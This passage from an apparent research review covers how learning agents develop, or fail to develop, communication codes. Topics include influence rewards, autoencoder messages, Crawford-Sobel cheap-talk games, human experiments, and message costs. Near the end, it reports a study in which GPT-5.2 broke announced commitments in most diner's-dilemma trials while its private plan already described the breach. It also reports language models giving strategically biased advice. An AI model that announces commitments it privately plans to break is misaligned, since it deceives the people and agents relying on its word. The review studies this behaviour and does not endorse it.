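Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent stood to gain from the channel during training. They calculated the receiver's potential gain as the reward of the best possible receiver for the current sender, minus the best reward without a channel. They calculated the sender's as the reward of the best possible sender for the current receiver, minus the reward of a sender that picks messages at random.

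In the two-state game, a sender that uses the right message 89% of the time gives its receiver a possible gain of 0.89 − 0.5 = 0.39. If the receiver ignores messages, the sender's possible gain is 0.

In the digit task without extra losses, both agents' possible gains stayed low throughout training. With the signalling loss, the receiver's possible gain rose first and the sender's followed. With the listening loss, the sender's rose first, because a receiver that reacts to messages gives the sender something to learn from. These measurements are the most direct evidence for the joint exploration account, because they show that each agent's incentive appears only after the other agent has changed its behaviour.

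### Rewarding a sender for its influence

Jaques and colleagues had earlier tried to solve the same problem from the sender's side alone. They turned their measure of causal influence into a reward. An agent's messages then earn

reward = α × task reward + β × Σ KL[ P(other's act given the message) ‖ P(other's act with messages averaged out) ]

where α and β are weights, the sum runs over the other agents, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Only the network layer that chooses messages receives the influence reward. The layer that chooses acts trains on the task reward alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that a receiver will therefore change its behaviour only when a message helps it, so that a sender can gain influence only by being informative.

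In the two games about sharing apples, where rewards are not fully shared and selfish behaviour benefits each agent in the short run, groups with the influence reward learned faster and received more reward for most of training. In the river-cleaning game, messages trained best on influence alone (α = 0). Across 100 training configurations, agents that were more open to influence also tended to receive more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in the river-cleaning game and 0.34 in the other.

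In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues gave the sender a similar reward and got 0 successful runs out of 50, the same as with no help. The reward brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt either. A sender can't earn it by influencing a receiver that ignores the channel, and even a responsive receiver doesn't push the sender towards a code. If a receiver follows m1 and m2 90% of the time, a sender that tosses a coin influences the receiver's acts as much as one that reports the state. The sender therefore earns the same influence reward for babbling as for telling the truth, and the receiver has no more reason to listen than before.

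The two sets of results may differ because of how the agents were built. In Jaques and colleagues' networks, the same layers produce both actions and messages, and Lowe and colleagues found that sharing layers can by itself make messages correlate with actions. Receivers would then have messages worth reacting to early in training. The sender in the digit task only sends messages, so it has no other actions for its messages to correlate with. Neither group tested this explanation.

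### The same two bits, written by hand or learned

These experiments show that agents can fail to find a code, but they don't separate the loss due to the search from the loss due to a narrow channel. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, by Mihir Chauhan and Aniket Bera, separates the two by giving a hand-written code and a learned one the same number of bits. Each of its three simulated robot tasks has a hidden fact with four possible values, such as which of four places is the target. One robot knows the fact and may send the other 2 bits per decision, which the hand-written code uses to name the value. Two bits are just enough to do this.

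The tasks differ in how closely the robots' bodies are linked. In one, a flying robot can see which sector holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there, so the message is the only connection between them. In another, two arms must carry a bar together to a target that one arm cannot see. Chauhan and Bera also removed the bar's position from that arm's observations, since an arm that can see the bar can simply follow its partner. In the last, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

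Chauhan and Bera trained every version 25 times from different random starting points. The oracle in the table is a channel without the 2-bit limit.

| Share of successful attempts | Not linked (vehicles) | Partly linked (arms) | Rigidly linked (humanoids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle channel | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Hand-written 2-bit code | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned 2-bit code | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
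| Silence | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

The humanoids had nothing useful to communicate, since even the unlimited channel improved on silence by only 0.001. Chauhan and Bera point out that much earlier work on simulated bodies split a single robot into several agents, which links the agents as rigidly as possible. An unused channel in such a task is not evidence that learning failed.

When the robots were not linked, learning worked almost perfectly. The silent vehicle's score of 0.000 exaggerates the gain from communication, because that vehicle learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for moving. A simple script that drove to a guessed sector succeeded 24.2% of the time.

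For the arms, the hand-written code reached 0.936 with two bits, but the learned code scored only 0.068 above silence, less than the margin of error of 0.163. The runs were more uneven than these averages show. Counting only the middle half of the runs, the hand-written code scored 1.000, the learned code 0.482 and silence 0.368.

To find out what went wrong, Chauhan and Bera took the networks from runs with the hand-written code, where the receivers had learned to follow a 2-bit message. They paired these networks with a sender that had never learned to send one. The learned code then reached 0.857, up from 0.562. It improved in 16 of the 25 pairs of runs, got worse in 2 and tied in 7. They conclude that two bits can carry a good learned code and that continued training does not destroy it, so the agents fail at discovering the code.

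The comparison has confounds that Chauhan and Bera acknowledge. The transplant carried over both arms' movement skills and the part of the network that estimates future reward. The new run also added 15 million training steps to the 15 million in the earlier run. The rise of 0.295 therefore reflects better movement and twice the training as well as a receiver that listens. Their conclusion rests on ruling out the other two failures, not on the size of the rise. Still, nobody ran a control, such as an ordinary run of 30 million steps, to settle how much the listening receiver contributed. They also used only one family of learning algorithms, and a variant that estimated rewards centrally did no better, with 0.531 over 11 runs.

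Training length matters in these experiments. The learned sender used essentially one message for about the first 2 million steps, and a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. The two-state game has the same long flat stretch before a code forms.

The results also complicate the 2016 ranking of DIAL above RIAL. Chauhan and Bera's learned code used a form of DIAL, and RIAL beat it in the arms task. RIAL scored 0.691, which was clearly better than silence but 0.245 below the hand-written code. Passing gradients through the channel therefore doesn't solve the problem in every task. It helped in the two-state game because it removed the noise from the receiver's choices, but a long task in which two arms must keep hold of a bar has other sources of noise.

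Chauhan and Bera also tested the losses of Eccles and colleagues, which reward signalling and listening, but only in the easy task with the vehicles. Agents trained with the losses scored 0.931, slightly worse than the 0.983 scored with a plain channel. When a plain channel already succeeds, the extra losses can only pull the agents away from the task reward. This result is little evidence about the arms task, where the losses might have helped. Chauhan and Bera did not report trying them there.

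Successful runs ended with different codes. When Chauhan and Bera paired a sender from one vehicle run with a receiver from another, success fell from 0.980 to 0.144. Translating one sender's messages into the other's closed at most 23% of the gap. Each learned code mixed the goal's sector with the direction the vehicle should steer, so there was no clean vocabulary to translate.

### Why a wider channel can make the search harder

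Giving agents a larger channel can make it harder for them to find a working code. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* tested this with two agents that had to occupy two different goals on a grid, where each could see only its surroundings. With one bit per step, agents using a learned code succeeded in 30.8% of attempts on a 10-by-10 grid and 12.2% on a 15-by-15 grid, against 0.0% for agents without a channel. No version with more than one symbol per step, or more than three possible symbols, exceeded a 1% success rate.

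With more messages to choose from, agents use each one less often and get less feedback on it, and there are more possible codes. The channel also gives the receiver extra input, which is noise until a code exists. Making a code necessary doesn't make it easier to find. In one experiment, each agent could see only its partner's goal, so the agents couldn't succeed without communicating, and they still failed to learn.

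In the same experiments, agents that sent a compressed version of their own planned path succeeded 99.9% and 96.5% of the time. This comparison is weaker than Chauhan and Bera's because the planned-path message had 24 bits (eight symbols with eight possible values each), while the learned message had one. Part of the gap may therefore come from bandwidth, although the wider learned channels also failed, which suggests that extra bits alone would not have closed it.

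### Giving messages a meaning without the reward

The sender can also learn what to say from a task that doesn't involve the receiver. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress what the agent sees into a short string of symbols and reconstruct the original from it. The agent sent this string as its message, and the receivers learned to use it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

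This removes half of the joint exploration problem. Even if the receiver ignores the messages, they depend on the situation from early in training, and their meaning does not shift in response. In the two-state game, the sender would learn to send different messages in states A and B because it could not otherwise reconstruct the state, and the receiver would receive a consistent, informative signal.

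Lin and colleagues compared their method with others in three cooperative games. In one, each agent has to name the category of a photograph that only the other can see. In another, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search for a goal, which they can find without communicating, though more slowly.

| Training method | Photograph game: reward | Door game: reward | Goal search: steps needed |
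|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Messages as actions | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Messages as actions, with the signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder messages | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

When Lin and colleagues trained the sender with reinforcement learning as well as the autoencoder, the agents did worse in the photograph and door games and no better in the goal search. They suggest that the rewards gave the sender conflicting training signals, which brought back the joint exploration problem.

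The drawback of the method is that an autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the scene, which may not be what the receiver needs. Lin and colleagues say their method may fail where agents have to be selective. Chauhan and Bera prove that when the channel is tightly limited, the best message depends on what would change the receiver's decision. In a small example they solved exactly, a code that reconstructed the state as well as possible wasted 47% of the value of communicating. The size of this waste depends on the example, and a wide enough channel would remove it. In their vehicle task, autoencoder messages scored 0.931, the same as messages trained with the training losses of Eccles and colleagues.

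*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) trains each agent to reconstruct its own observation from all the agents' messages together, and prevents the task reward from changing how the agent sends messages. Lin and colleagues' method is the special case where each agent reconstructs from its own message alone. Yoshida and Taniguchi report that their agents did better than agents that treat messages as actions, even where a message brought the sender no direct benefit. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) describes a broader shift in the field from training messages on reward alone to giving them their own training objective.

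### When agents first have to find the channel

Most experiments give agents a channel that always works. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a maze where a message gets through only when both agents stand in working phone booths. Only the sender knows which of two exits the receiver should take. The right exit earns 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

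The agents can only start developing a code by going to a booth, but they gain nothing by going there until they have one. Every standard method that Lo and colleagues tried ended at 0.25, including two that have central access to more information during learning and one that uses the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues.

Lo and colleagues split the learning into two stages. In the discovery stage, the sender earned a bonus for mutual information between its own actions and what the receiver observed. The influence reward depends instead on changing what the receiver does, which a message can do only if the receiver already listens. A message changes what the receiver observes as soon as the channel works, so the sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps before any code existed. In this stage, Lo and colleagues also used a learning method that stops agents from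 reading meaning into each other's actions, to keep accidental habits from forming.

In the later stage, training switched to DIAL, and the agents learned a code that earned well above 0.25. The receiver waited at its booth for the message and then went to the correct exit. When either the bonus or DIAL was removed, the agents went back to guessing. The result comes from four runs in a simple maze, and the method needs a simulator that can calculate the mutual information, so it is more a demonstration than a general tool.

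### Agents that start with a shared language

Large language models avoid most of the search for a code because they already share a language. If one model writes that the state is A, another model of similar ability will read it correctly the first time. In the two-state game, this means the sender and receiver both signal and respond strongly from the first round, so they start far from the flat region around babbling where small networks get stuck. The arms that started with a listening receiver had only the receiver's part of this advantage.

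The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) draws a related contrast between agents in the older experiments and language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. The older agents usually learn their messages while their fairly small networks are being trained. Language models already have large representations, which engineers must expose, align between models and reuse without damaging existing abilities. Different models may represent the same thing with different numbers, so they can again need to find a shared code once they stop using words.

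Agents that share a language may still not use a channel. The Fable 5.1 agents that never opened each other's posts would have understood them at once, so the joint exploration problem does not explain why they didn't look. An engineer who finds such a channel idle should first check whether the messages would have helped and whether the agents had any reason to expect that. Signalling losses, autoencoders and other remedies for meaningless symbols address a problem these agents don't have.

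## Experiments with agents whose interests partly conflict

Most of the agents that failed to find a code in training earned the same reward, so neither could gain by misleading the other. When rewards differ, a channel may also go unused because one agent does better without it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, messages carry less information as the conflict of interest grows, and none beyond a certain level. Researchers have tested this prediction on neural networks, simpler learning programs, people and language models.

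### Bargaining with and without a shared code

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent communication through negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10 points apiece. On its turn, an agent either proposed a division or ended the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

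In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. By the fourth turn they had agreed on a division worth 37 points to A and 35 to B, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

The agents had two possible channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals. The game fixed what a proposal meant, and a proposal bound the agent who made it if the other accepted. The free channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols that committed the sender to nothing. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals, but each had to accept or refuse the other's without seeing them.

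Cao and colleagues trained "selfish" agents, which each earned their own points, and "prosocial" agents, which each earned the pair's total. The table shows the share of the best possible total that the agents earned, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agents | Proposals only | Free symbols only | Both channels | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

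In experiments by Cao and colleagues, selfish agents that could see each other's proposals divided the items about evenly, with each giving up items it valued less. With only the free channel, they did no better than with no channel at all, and most of their messages were a single symbol repeated. The researchers also trained a separate network to guess the agents' hidden values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it guessed agent B's values correctly 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

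For prosocial pairs, the network predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time but A's only 26%. B had become the sender, and A, the receiver, compared B's values with its own and worked out the division. The channel raised the pairs' score only from 0.95 to 0.99, because prosocial agents can do well without talking if one of them takes everything it values.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel's finding that communication stops once interests diverge far enough. But under that finding, agents can still exchange coarse messages when the conflict is small, and the experiment did not measure how much the agents' interests conflicted in the fruit game. It compared only two reward schemes, and interests were fully shared in one of them. Cao and colleagues also suspected that a single game gave the agents no chance to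 punish a liar later.

### A game with adjustable conflict

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the conclusion with a game that let them set the exact amount of conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver then picks a point. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round the circle than the sender's, but the receiver sees neither target. Each agent's loss is the distance in degrees between the chosen point and its own target.

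If the receiver guesses, each agent's loss averages 90. When b is 0, the agents want the same thing. When b is 180, their losses always add up to 180, so one agent can lower its loss only by raising the other's. For values in between, the losses add up to b at any point on the shorter arc between the two targets. With b = 60, for example, each agent loses 30 instead of 90 if the receiver picks the point halfway along that arc.

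Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks at seven values of b from 0 to 180, trying 100 combinations of training settings for each. The lowest total loss rose roughly in proportion to b. The agents did better than guessing when b was 90 or less. At 120, they transferred information erratically and in negligible amounts, and at 180 the messages carried no information.

The sender's incentives can explain where communication fails. A receiver that could work out the sender's target exactly would pick its own target, and the sender would lose b. This is better for the sender than a guessing receiver only if b is below 90. Above 90, the sender has a reason to hide its target, even though both agents would gain if the receiver chose a point halfway between their targets.

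The agents used standard learning rules, with no added rewards for influencing each other and no added losses to encourage signalling or listening. The sender learned by REINFORCE, a trial-and-error rule that makes a message more likely when it leads to a better result than usual. The receiver adjusted its network directly to reduce its own loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose this pairing because it had converged more reliably in earlier work. They rejected methods that pass the receiver's gradient to the sender, because the gradient would give the sender an unfair view of its opponent's policy.

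The agents mostly did not settle on fixed strategies. Their losses stayed steady while their codes shifted, much as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sender kept changing the meaning of its messages. The results therefore match the direction of Crawford and Sobel's prediction but do not show that the agents reached an equilibrium.

### When more information leaves the sender worse off

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with messages that could be any number instead of one of a fixed set of symbols. The total loss fell, which would normally count as better communication. But when b was 120 or 150, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender lost about b, more than it would have with no channel.

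The sender leaked information it would have done better to hide. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and reserve the word communication for exchanges that benefit both agents. Neither total reward nor causal influence distinguishes manipulation from communication, although both are common measures of success when agents share a reward.

They suggest choosing between training settings by adding up the squares of the agents' losses. With b = 120, losses of 0 and 120 have the same sum as losses of 60 and 60, but the sum of their squares is 14,400 instead of 7,200. The squared measure therefore favours settings in which the agents share the unavoidable loss.

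The manipulation came partly from how the sender's network represented randomness in its messages. The network set each message's average and how much it varied at random. When the researchers had the network learn the logarithm of that variation instead of the variation itself, most of the manipulation disappeared and the agents shared the losses more evenly, even with b = 120. The sender had probably been losing because it was learning badly.

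### Why the selfish negotiators stayed silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues then tried to replicate the fruit game experiment. After several weeks of work with help from the original researchers, they reproduced most of the results for selfish agents, but not those for the free channel. In the original experiment, selfish agents with the free channel took turns getting all the items, which averaged out to an even split. In the replication, agent A took nearly everything, as it did with no channel.

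To check whether the agents were failing to communicate only because they could not find a code, the researchers removed the need for one. For each of the three numbers in its proposal, an agent only had to choose whether to show it to the other agent or hide it. Agent B showed many of its numbers, but agent A learned to hide all of its own, and the rewards did not change.

Without communication, B learned to accept whatever A proposed, so A got almost everything, whereas visible proposals led to a roughly even split. The channel went unused because A did best by hiding its proposals. Signalling losses or a larger vocabulary would not have changed A's incentives.

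The researchers then changed the end of the game so that an agent could no longer accept a proposal unseen, but had to make one that matched the other agent's last proposal. Both agents now did badly without communication. They both earned clearly more with the free channel, although their rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low.

This result refutes the claim that selfish agents cannot learn to use free messages. But the new rule also gave the agents a strong shared interest in matching proposals, which they could not do without communicating. The result shows that selfish agents will talk when both can gain from it. Cao and colleagues are still right about the original game, where A could not gain from talking.

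### Two learning programs in the Crawford-Sobel game

Nobody has worked out the equilibria of the game on the circle, so we cannot tell from its results how close agents come to the theoretical limit. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used a version of Crawford and Sobel's original game with six states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven possible actions from 0 to 1. Again, b is the sender's bias towards higher actions.

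Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5, with up to 10 million rounds per simulation. Both agents learned by Q-learning and explored less over time. The receiver had to learn from its own rewards, unlike the one in Calvano and colleagues' main model.

The sender's incentives at the edge of each group of states determine the best equilibrium at each bias. The last column gives the information in the message as a share of the information needed to identify the state.

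| Bias b | Groups of states that share a message | Share of information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None: every state has its own message | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | {0}, {0.2, 0.4}, {0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | {0, 0.2}, {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | {0}, {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.25 |
| Above 0.3 | Babbling | 0 |

Every simulation converged, and most ended in an exact equilibrium. The exceptions were mostly near the biases where the perfect code or the last informative code disappears, and even there the agents could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching strategy. The sender in Calvano and colleagues' study kept cycling when it had a bias, but it never stopped exploring.

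The messages became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the best equilibrium or the next best. Below 0.1, they communicated less than theory allows. They used the perfect code only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had dropped to the three-group code in the second row of the table, which carries 0.56 of the information, although the perfect code (1.00) was still available.

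Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the agents drop to a less informative code when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between it and the more informative one. But the sender's average loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in every equilibrium, so its preference for the more informative code does not shrink as b grows. Instead, senders at the edges of the groups come closer to preferring a neighboring group's action. For example, the receiver's actions in the three-group code are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. When b is 0.14, a sender in state 0.4 wants the action 0.54, which is 0.24 from the action it gets and 0.26 from the next one up. A little noise in the receiver's choices can lead this sender to exaggerate, and the code then breaks down.

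Condorelli and Furlan checked whether their results depended on the details of the set-up.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploration falls more slowly | Closer to the best equilibrium |
| Three messages instead of six | The most informative equilibrium that three messages allow |
| Nine messages | Same pattern, slower learning; the sender leaves the extra messages unused |
| Nine or 21 actions | Same main pattern |
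| Three or nine states | Same pattern, with more noise for nine |
| Other loss functions | Same pattern |
| High states more common | Roughly the best equilibrium |
| Low states more common | Roughly the best equilibrium, but the receiver sometimes earns less than from babbling and the sender more |

They have no convincing explanation for the last result. The receiver would have done better to ignore the messages, so this is another case in which information transfer benefits only one side, this time the sender.

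These agents escaped babbling wherever something better existed, whereas many neural networks in the previous section did not. Their game was much easier to explore. It had only 36 combinations of state and message, and the agents typically played several hundred thousand rounds. The receiver could also choose intermediate actions, so even a slightly informative message could change its choice.

### People reveal more than the theory allows

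Economists had tested the theory on people long before. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) found that messages became less informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged, but the best equilibrium did not explain their subjects' behavior. The game had four states and four actions, so a receiver who learned nothing was indifferent between the two middle actions. A receiver who broke the tie by following the message would appear to trust the sender.

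Cai and Wang (2003) removed this ambiguity in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when that number equalled the state, and the sender earned most when it equalled the state plus d. Students played for money through computers, and no two were paired more than once. The table compares correlations in the best equilibrium with those in the experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

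| Difference d | State and message: theory | State and message: people | State and action: theory | State and action: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As d grew, senders put less information into their messages and receivers relied on them less, as the theory predicts. But whenever d was large enough to rule out a perfect code, the messages were more informative than in the best equilibrium, which economists call overcommunication. Even with d = 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, the messages carried some information about the state.

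The extra information did not always lead to better decisions. With d at 1.2 and 2, the receivers' actions matched the state slightly less closely than in the best equilibrium, because senders and receivers often misread each other. Average earnings were close to predictions. With d = 4, senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5, while receivers earned 65.8 instead of 71.6 because they trusted the messages. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players moved towards equilibrium over the 31 rounds.

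Cai and Wang explain the results with level-k, a theory of limited reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step ahead expects to be believed, so it names the number it wants the receiver to choose, which is the true state plus d. A receiver one step ahead of that sender subtracts d from the message. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their subjects to one of these types or the next ones up. When d was 4, 44% of the "5" messages were sent in state 1, as expected from a sender one step ahead, since 1 + 4 = 5.

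A second theory, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that people judge one another correctly and usually, but not always, choose their best option. It fits the same data fairly well. The noisy choices it predicts resemble those of a learning program with an entropy bonus.

People may also overcommunicate because they dislike lying or care about the other player. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tests these explanations against each other. In its main game, the sender knew whether a colour was blue or green. A sender who saw green would gain if the receiver believed the colour was blue, so babbling was the only equilibrium. The subjects also played a game about announced plans, and reported a private number to the experimenter with no other player to deceive.

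Honesty in the private reports barely predicted how honest a subject was in the two games. Telling subjects whether a round would count towards the other player's pay did not change their behaviour, so concern for the other player had little effect. Subjects played in teams of two and exchanged advice, which revealed what they expected of their opponents. Most senders in the colour game did what was best given those expectations, but the expectations were wrong. Lafky and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs about how others reason are the main cause of overcommunication.

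Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private preferences advise one receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more over time, and communication broke down. Two competing senders may have more reason than a single sender to increase their exaggeration, so this does not contradict Cai and Wang's finding of no learning.

### Language models as biased advisers

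Like people, language models share a language, so they can start from literal truth. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model learned the state, a number between 0 and 1, along with the bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The researchers collected 39,569 responses. The table gives the information in the messages on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, averaged over seven models. The average excludes the eighth, Llama-3.3-70B, because it broke the required format too often.

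| Bias b | Best equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still revealed 4.5 times as much as the best equilibrium allows. They usually announced the state plus the bias instead of making vague claims. With a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.08, the typical message was 0.58. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

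These models behaved like Cai and Wang's one-step-ahead sender and named the action they wanted. A receiver that believed every message would have taken that action. The receiver here was a statistical program fitted to the messages, and it learned to subtract the bias. Its choices were therefore close to the true state, and the sender's loss was close to b².

Vague messages would have been worse for the sender. At a bias of 0.12, the typical model lost 0.016 per message, while a sender playing the best equilibrium would have lost 0.050, because the receiver's errors also hurt the sender. That equilibrium requires a receiver that would discount exact claims further, which a program fitted to the sender's actual messages does not do. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that their results do not show what models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

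Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The successful models may have recalled the formula from their training data instead of deriving it. When the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that no equilibrium has, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected the mistake with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

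How often models keep their word depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six games where players announced non-binding commitments. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials of the diner's dilemma, where people split a bill and each gains by ordering something expensive. It broke them in 15.3% of trials of the weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution. Farrell and Rabin's test of whether a promise is self-committing separates these two games, because a player who expects others to contribute a lot gains by doing the same, while a diner gains by overspending whatever the others do. In most cases where a model broke a commitment, its private plan had already described the breach.

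### What conflict of interest predicts

In every experiment that tested several levels of conflict, agents communicated less information as conflict increased. This held for neural networks that never settled on a strategy, Q-learning programs that did, students and language models. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts the same pattern, but it assumes players who reason perfectly, and none of these did.

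The theory poorly predicts how much information agents will exchange at a given level of conflict. Q-learning agents with a small bias settled on a code that carried about half the available information, although a perfect code was also an equilibrium. People and language models exchanged more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, because they started from the ordinary meaning of the words and reasoned only a step or two away from it. Agents with no shared words lack that starting point, so they are more likely to stay within the theoretical limit, though this isn't guaranteed.

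## Why designers charge agents for messages, and what the charge does

Designers work hard to get agents to communicate through a channel, and then often penalize them for sending messages. These practices are compatible because many network designs broadcast by default, so babbling agents, whose messages carry no information, may still send one at every step.

*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) measured this in a game called Secret. Five agents each choose one of 20 actions at each of 20 steps, and only one of the actions earns a reward. One agent knows which, so a single broadcast would be enough to tell the others. In an ordinary network, every agent sent 76 messages per episode, one to each of its four teammates at 19 steps. In IC3Net, an earlier design in which agents learn from the task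 reward when to send, the four agents that didn't know the rewarded action still sent about 46 messages each.

Most of the messages agents send can be useless, even in games that require communication. In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues studied IC3Net agents that sent a message at every step, and checked whether sending each kind of message changed the reward. In six versions of a traffic game and a hunting game, between 50% and 96% of the messages did not affect the reward.

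Messages can also be far longer than necessary. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, 2019) trained a sender to name one of 1,000 items, some much more common than others, with a string of up to 30 symbols. The table gives average message lengths for a 40-symbol alphabet, counting the end-of-message symbol and weighting each item by its frequency.

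| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Trained agents, free length | 29.4 |

The agents also gave their longest strings to the most common items, whereas common words in human languages tend to be short. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver, which can tell long strings apart more easily because they put even an untrained network into more widely separated internal states. Training also did not penalize the sender for using long strings.

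Messages use bandwidth, battery power and computing time. If each of N agents messages every other agent, one step takes N × (N − 1) messages, or 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 papers and found that this growth makes such designs hard to use in large groups.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, worked out what a noiseless radio link allows. Suppose an agent sends n messages per second, each a list of d numbers rounded to steps of size Δ, over a link with bandwidth B and K signal levels. The entropy of a message, which measures how much it varies, can then be at most

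2B log₂ K / n + d log₂ Δ

Halving the bandwidth or doubling the sending rate halves the first term. Agents on a low-bandwidth link therefore have to send messages less often or vary them less.

### What each kind of charge counts

A charge is usually a term that lowers the reward or raises the loss in training. We can compare the common kinds of charge in the two-state game by making one of the two signals silence, as Skyrms suggested. One sender follows a perfect code, speaking in state A and staying silent in state B. Another tosses a coin to decide whether to speak.

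| Charge | Term in training | Perfect code pays, per round | Coin-tosser pays, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per message | reward − λ × number of messages | λ/2 | λ/2 |
| Message budget, here 30% of rounds | reward − λ × (share of rounds with a message − 0.3)² | 0.04λ | 0.04λ |
| Limit on information | reward − β × mutual information between what the sender sees and what it sends | 0.693β | 0 |
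| Price on length | loss + α × number of symbols | α/2 | α/2 |
| Opportunity cost | none, because speaking uses up a turn | half a turn | half a turn |

Most of these charges are the same whether messages follow a code or are random noise. The information limit is the exception, because it charges only for messages that depend on the situation. Eccles and colleagues' signalling loss does the opposite and rewards that dependence. None of the charges is meant to make messages believable, which requires a cost that differs between kinds of sender.

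A designer who charges agents per message has to guess which charge will produce the desired amount of traffic, whereas a budget sets the amount directly. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues penalised agents for the gap between how often they sent messages and how often they were allowed to. The penalty also depended on how fast the gap was changing and how much had built up over time, as in cruise control. The method worked only within narrow ranges of its settings.

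The information limit comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a task. Mutual information is hard to calculate for large networks, so Wang and colleagues penalised an upper bound on it, the distance between the distribution of the sender's messages and a fixed bell curve. A narrow curve forces messages to vary little, which also limits their entropy. Without that limit on entropy, an agent that sent the results of coin tosses would incur no penalty under an information limit and still fill the link with noise.

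### A price on speaking in the two-state game

Suppose that in the two-state game, sending m1 subtracts c from the reward that both agents share, and silence is free. A pair with a perfect code sends m1 in half the rounds and averages 1 − c/2, while a pair that never sends it averages 0.5. The code therefore gives a higher average reward whenever c is below 1.

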